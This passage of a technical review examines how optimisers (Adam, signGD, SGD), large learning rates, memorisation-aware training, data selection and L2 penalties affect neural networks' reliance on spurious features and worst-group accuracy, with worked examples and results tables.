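With many noise features, the same criterion does badly. Suppose the noise in the 1,000-point example is Gaussian and spread over a very large number of coordinates. Once the largest weight is t, raising the size of any other weight to t leaves the maximum unchanged, so nearly every noise coordinate gets a weight of t or −t. The invariant and spurious features also get weights of t. A new minority point then has an average score of t − 5t = −4t, but its noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of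 √1,800 × t, or about 42t. The classifier gets about 54% of new minority points and 44% of new majority points wrong, which is close to guessing. So if Adam does better than SGD on minority groups in real networks, this linear limit is unlikely to be the reason.

The limit of training depends on the details of the setup. Vasudeva and colleagues also cite a 2021 result that, on homogeneous networks, RMSprop, a close relative of Adam, has the same Euclidean margin-maximization problem as gradient descent.

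### Adam and the features a network learns

Vasudeva and colleagues' own theorem is about feature learning, not margins. In one of their simulations, examples labeled −1 cluster around (−0.375, 0), and examples labeled +1 form two clusters, around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The noise in each cluster has standard deviation 0.1. The best boundary is bent because the two positive clusters lie above and below the horizontal axis.

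The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and its output weights are fixed. With unlimited data and a loss equal to minus y times the score, gradient descent provably turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, so the network uses only x₁. Under signGD, units with a positive output weight settle on the two diagonals instead, so the network uses both coordinates.

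The difference comes from the size of the vertical part of the gradient. For a unit that points nearly along the axis, the vertical contributions of the upper and lower clusters almost cancel, so the gradient is mostly horizontal. Gradient descent keeps these proportions in its step, which turns the unit further towards the axis, where the vertical part is even smaller. SignGD takes a full vertical step however small that part is.

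For the clusters above, the rule "x₁ is positive" has an error rate of about 0.62%. The bent rule "3x₁ + |x₂| is positive", which Vasudeva and colleagues use to represent signGD's solution, has an error rate of about 0.07%. The difference agrees with their simulation, where Adam was 0.55 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent.

Neither coordinate is spurious, though. The clusters also overlap, so no classifier can separate them given unlimited data, and there is no margin to maximise. Applying the result to spurious correlations requires also assuming that gradient descent would settle on the spurious feature.

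Experiments with a planted shortcut support that assumption. In one, networks learned to distinguish the digit 0, marked with a small red patch, from the digits 1 and 2, marked with a green patch. When Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colours in testing, a two-layer network trained with SGD was 66.6% accurate and one trained with Adam was 86% accurate. Predictions matched those of a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images for the SGD network and 84% for the Adam network.

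On the usual benchmarks, the evidence that Adam gives "significantly better" worst-group accuracy is weaker than their summary implies. The table shows accuracy in per cent and, for the worst group, the spread over four runs.

| Dataset | SGD, average | Adam, average | SGD, worst group | Adam, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.7 | 86.3 | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 93.7 | 94.1 | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
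| MultiNLI | 80.2 | 81.8 | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 73.0 | 83.7 | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

On the two image datasets, the differences between Adam and SGD are within the spread, even though Vasudeva and colleagues tried four settings for Adam and only one, taken from earlier work, for SGD. Adam's gains on text are large, but SGD is an unusual choice for language models. Its average accuracy on CivilComments was also almost 11 points lower than Adam's, so it may simply have trained that model poorly.

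### Large learning rates

The step size, or learning rate, can greatly change which solution training finds in a network, whereas any sufficiently small step size leads to the same direction for a linear classifier on separable data. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) generally trained networks at a constant learning rate, without an L1 or L2 penalty, until the networks fitted every training example.

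Their datasets include Colored MNIST, where colour is the spurious feature, and Double MNIST, where a bright digit usually matches a dimmer one that determines the label. In both, the spurious feature disagrees with the label in 2.5% of training images. MNIST-CIFAR is a ten-class version of Dominoes. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over the learning rates they tried. This is worst-group accuracy for CelebA and, for the other datasets, accuracy on test images in which the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

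| Dataset | Network | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer, pre-trained | 40.9 | 48.2 |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. On Colored MNIST, the larger networks were less accurate than the fully connected one at their lowest learning rates and more accurate at their highest, so the effect of model size depended on how the networks were trained.

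The proposed mechanism starts early in training, when the network relies on the spurious feature and misclassifies the minority examples. A large learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in these wrong predictions. Suppose majority examples score k and minority examples −k under the logistic loss, with 2.5% of examples in the minority. The minority accounts for about 10% of the total loss at k = 1 and 95% at k = 5. This larger share strongly pushes the network to stop using the spurious feature, as if the minority examples had been given more weight. With a small learning rate, the minority never dominates the loss to the same degree, and the network can keep using the spurious feature while it memorises the minority examples.

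Barsbey and colleagues found that, across learning rates, accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of a mini-batch's loss that came from minority examples at any point in training. On ordinary CIFAR-10, starting with a high learning rate and lowering it after about 1,000 steps gave almost the full benefit, which is consistent with an effect early in training. But the correlation doesn't prove that the loss share causes the improvement, and they say their account is far from a complete explanation.

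They also tested a suggestion by Puli and colleagues that large learning rates help by bringing a network closer to uniform margins. If so, average losses on majority and minority examples should be closer together at a high learning rate than at a low one. They were slightly further apart at the high rate on Colored MNIST and much further apart on Double MNIST. The ratio of the two losses was 0.0034 at the high rate and 0.0039 at the low rate on Colored MNIST, and 0.0000074 at the high rate and 0.0095 at the low rate on Double MNIST.

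Other settings could match the learning rate's effect on accuracy. In a separate comparison on Double MNIST with a ResNet-18, the best accuracy was 96.4% from tuning the learning rate, 96.6% from tuning the batch size and 97.1% from tuning the L2 penalty. Part of the case for large learning rates is that they also let one remove more of the network's units without losing accuracy.

### Training that accounts for memorisation

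If memorising removes the incentive to learn the invariant feature, one remedy is to find the examples that a network would get wrong without having memorised them. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* proposes a method called memorisation-aware training (MAT):

1. Train two networks on random halves of the data, so that every example has a prediction from a network that never trained on it.
2. Convert these held-out predictions into a probability for each label, using how often such predictions turned out to be right.
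3. Train a new network, adding the logarithm of each label's probability to its score for that label.

With two classes, an image of a cow on grass with a held-out probability of 95% for "cow" starts with a bonus of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. An image of a cow on sand with a probability of 5% starts with an equal penalty, which the network has to learn to offset.

This shift is an additive term like the one in the logit-adjusted loss, so it would have no effect on a linear classifier trained to the limit. MAT avoids that limit by stopping training when worst-group accuracy on validation data no longer improves.

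When group labels were used only for validation, MAT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. The gains on MultiNLI and CivilComments were 6.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Without any group labels, MAT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 68.1%, little better than the 67.2% from ordinary training.

These gains don't establish that memorisation caused the original failure. MAT puts more emphasis on examples that the spurious rule gets wrong, which would help no matter why the network relied on that rule.

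The paper's theoretical support comes from a linear model close to that of Sagawa and colleagues. Its theorem states that without noise features, the classifier uses the invariant feature, and that with them, it fits every training example but predicts the spurious attribute on new ones. The main statement requires the number of noise features d to be much larger than log n, where n is the number of training examples. This condition is too weak if minority examples make up a fixed share of the data. A linear classifier with far fewer features than training examples has nearly the same error in training as on new data from the same distribution, so it can't fit every minority example in training and then misclassify all new ones. The conclusion needs d to grow at least about as fast as n.

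Fazla and Hashemi use a similar pair of networks to choose training data. The first learns the spurious feature, because its training gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. The second is trained with the logarithm of the first network's predictions added to its scores. They measure each example's difficulty by its average loss during training, in place of a memorisation score that takes more computation. Examples that are hard for the first network probably belong to the minority, so the method keeps those first. It then uses the second network's losses to choose majority examples for any remaining places.

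An ordinary network trained on the selected 10% of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% when trained on all the data and 62.2% on a random 10%. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. A random 10% balanced using true group labels gave a similar worst-group accuracy of 92.7%, so selection had about the same effect as balanced subsampling but didn't need group labels. On MetaShift, selection did better than balanced subsampling (79.4% against 70.1%), which suggests that the choice of examples within a group also matters.

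### Penalties and model size in regression

A model can rely on a spurious feature without memorising a minority. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression in which d core features determine the label, up to noise, and d spurious features are correlated with the core ones. To measure reliance on the spurious features, they replace an input's core features with those of an unrelated input. With images, this would mean putting a truck in front of the blue background from a picture of a boat. Their measure, C, is the covariance between the model's output on the altered input and the original label. It is zero if the model ignores the spurious features.

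With at least 2d examples and no penalty, least squares has an average C of exactly zero, because it recovers the true weights apart from an error caused by label noise. An L2 penalty changes this. Their general formula becomes simple if every feature has variance 1 and each core feature has a correlation of α with one spurious partner:

C ≈ α²τ/((1 + τ)² − α²).

The effective penalty τ depends on the actual penalty λ through

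1 − λ/τ = (d/n)·[(1 + α)/(1 + α + τ) + (1 − α)/(1 − α + τ)].

With α = 0.8 and n = 4d, C is 0 without a penalty, rises to 0.11 at λ = 0.06 and 0.20 at λ = 0.45, then falls to 0.09 at λ = 4.6. Splitting the prediction between two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting all the weight on one. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights.

Choosing the penalty using ordinary held-out data doesn't solve the problem. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on the training distribution lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. They also link C to the variance of the spurious features, much as Holstege and colleagues do for classification. They find the same patterns on coloured digits and CIFAR-10.

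Having more features than examples also acts like a penalty. If n = d in the same example, there are twice as many features as examples, and the second equation gives τ = 0.6 even as λ shrinks to zero, so C is again 0.20. Bombari and Mondelli prove a related result for random-feature models, which behave like linear regression with a penalty that depends on the number of parameters. These results are for squared error and don't apply directly to a network trained with the logistic loss.

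*The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need overparameterisation. It defines stability as a large average distance between inputs and the decision boundary, which concerns small changes to an input in any direction, not the reversal of a spurious feature. The argument therefore doesn't contradict the harm from large models.
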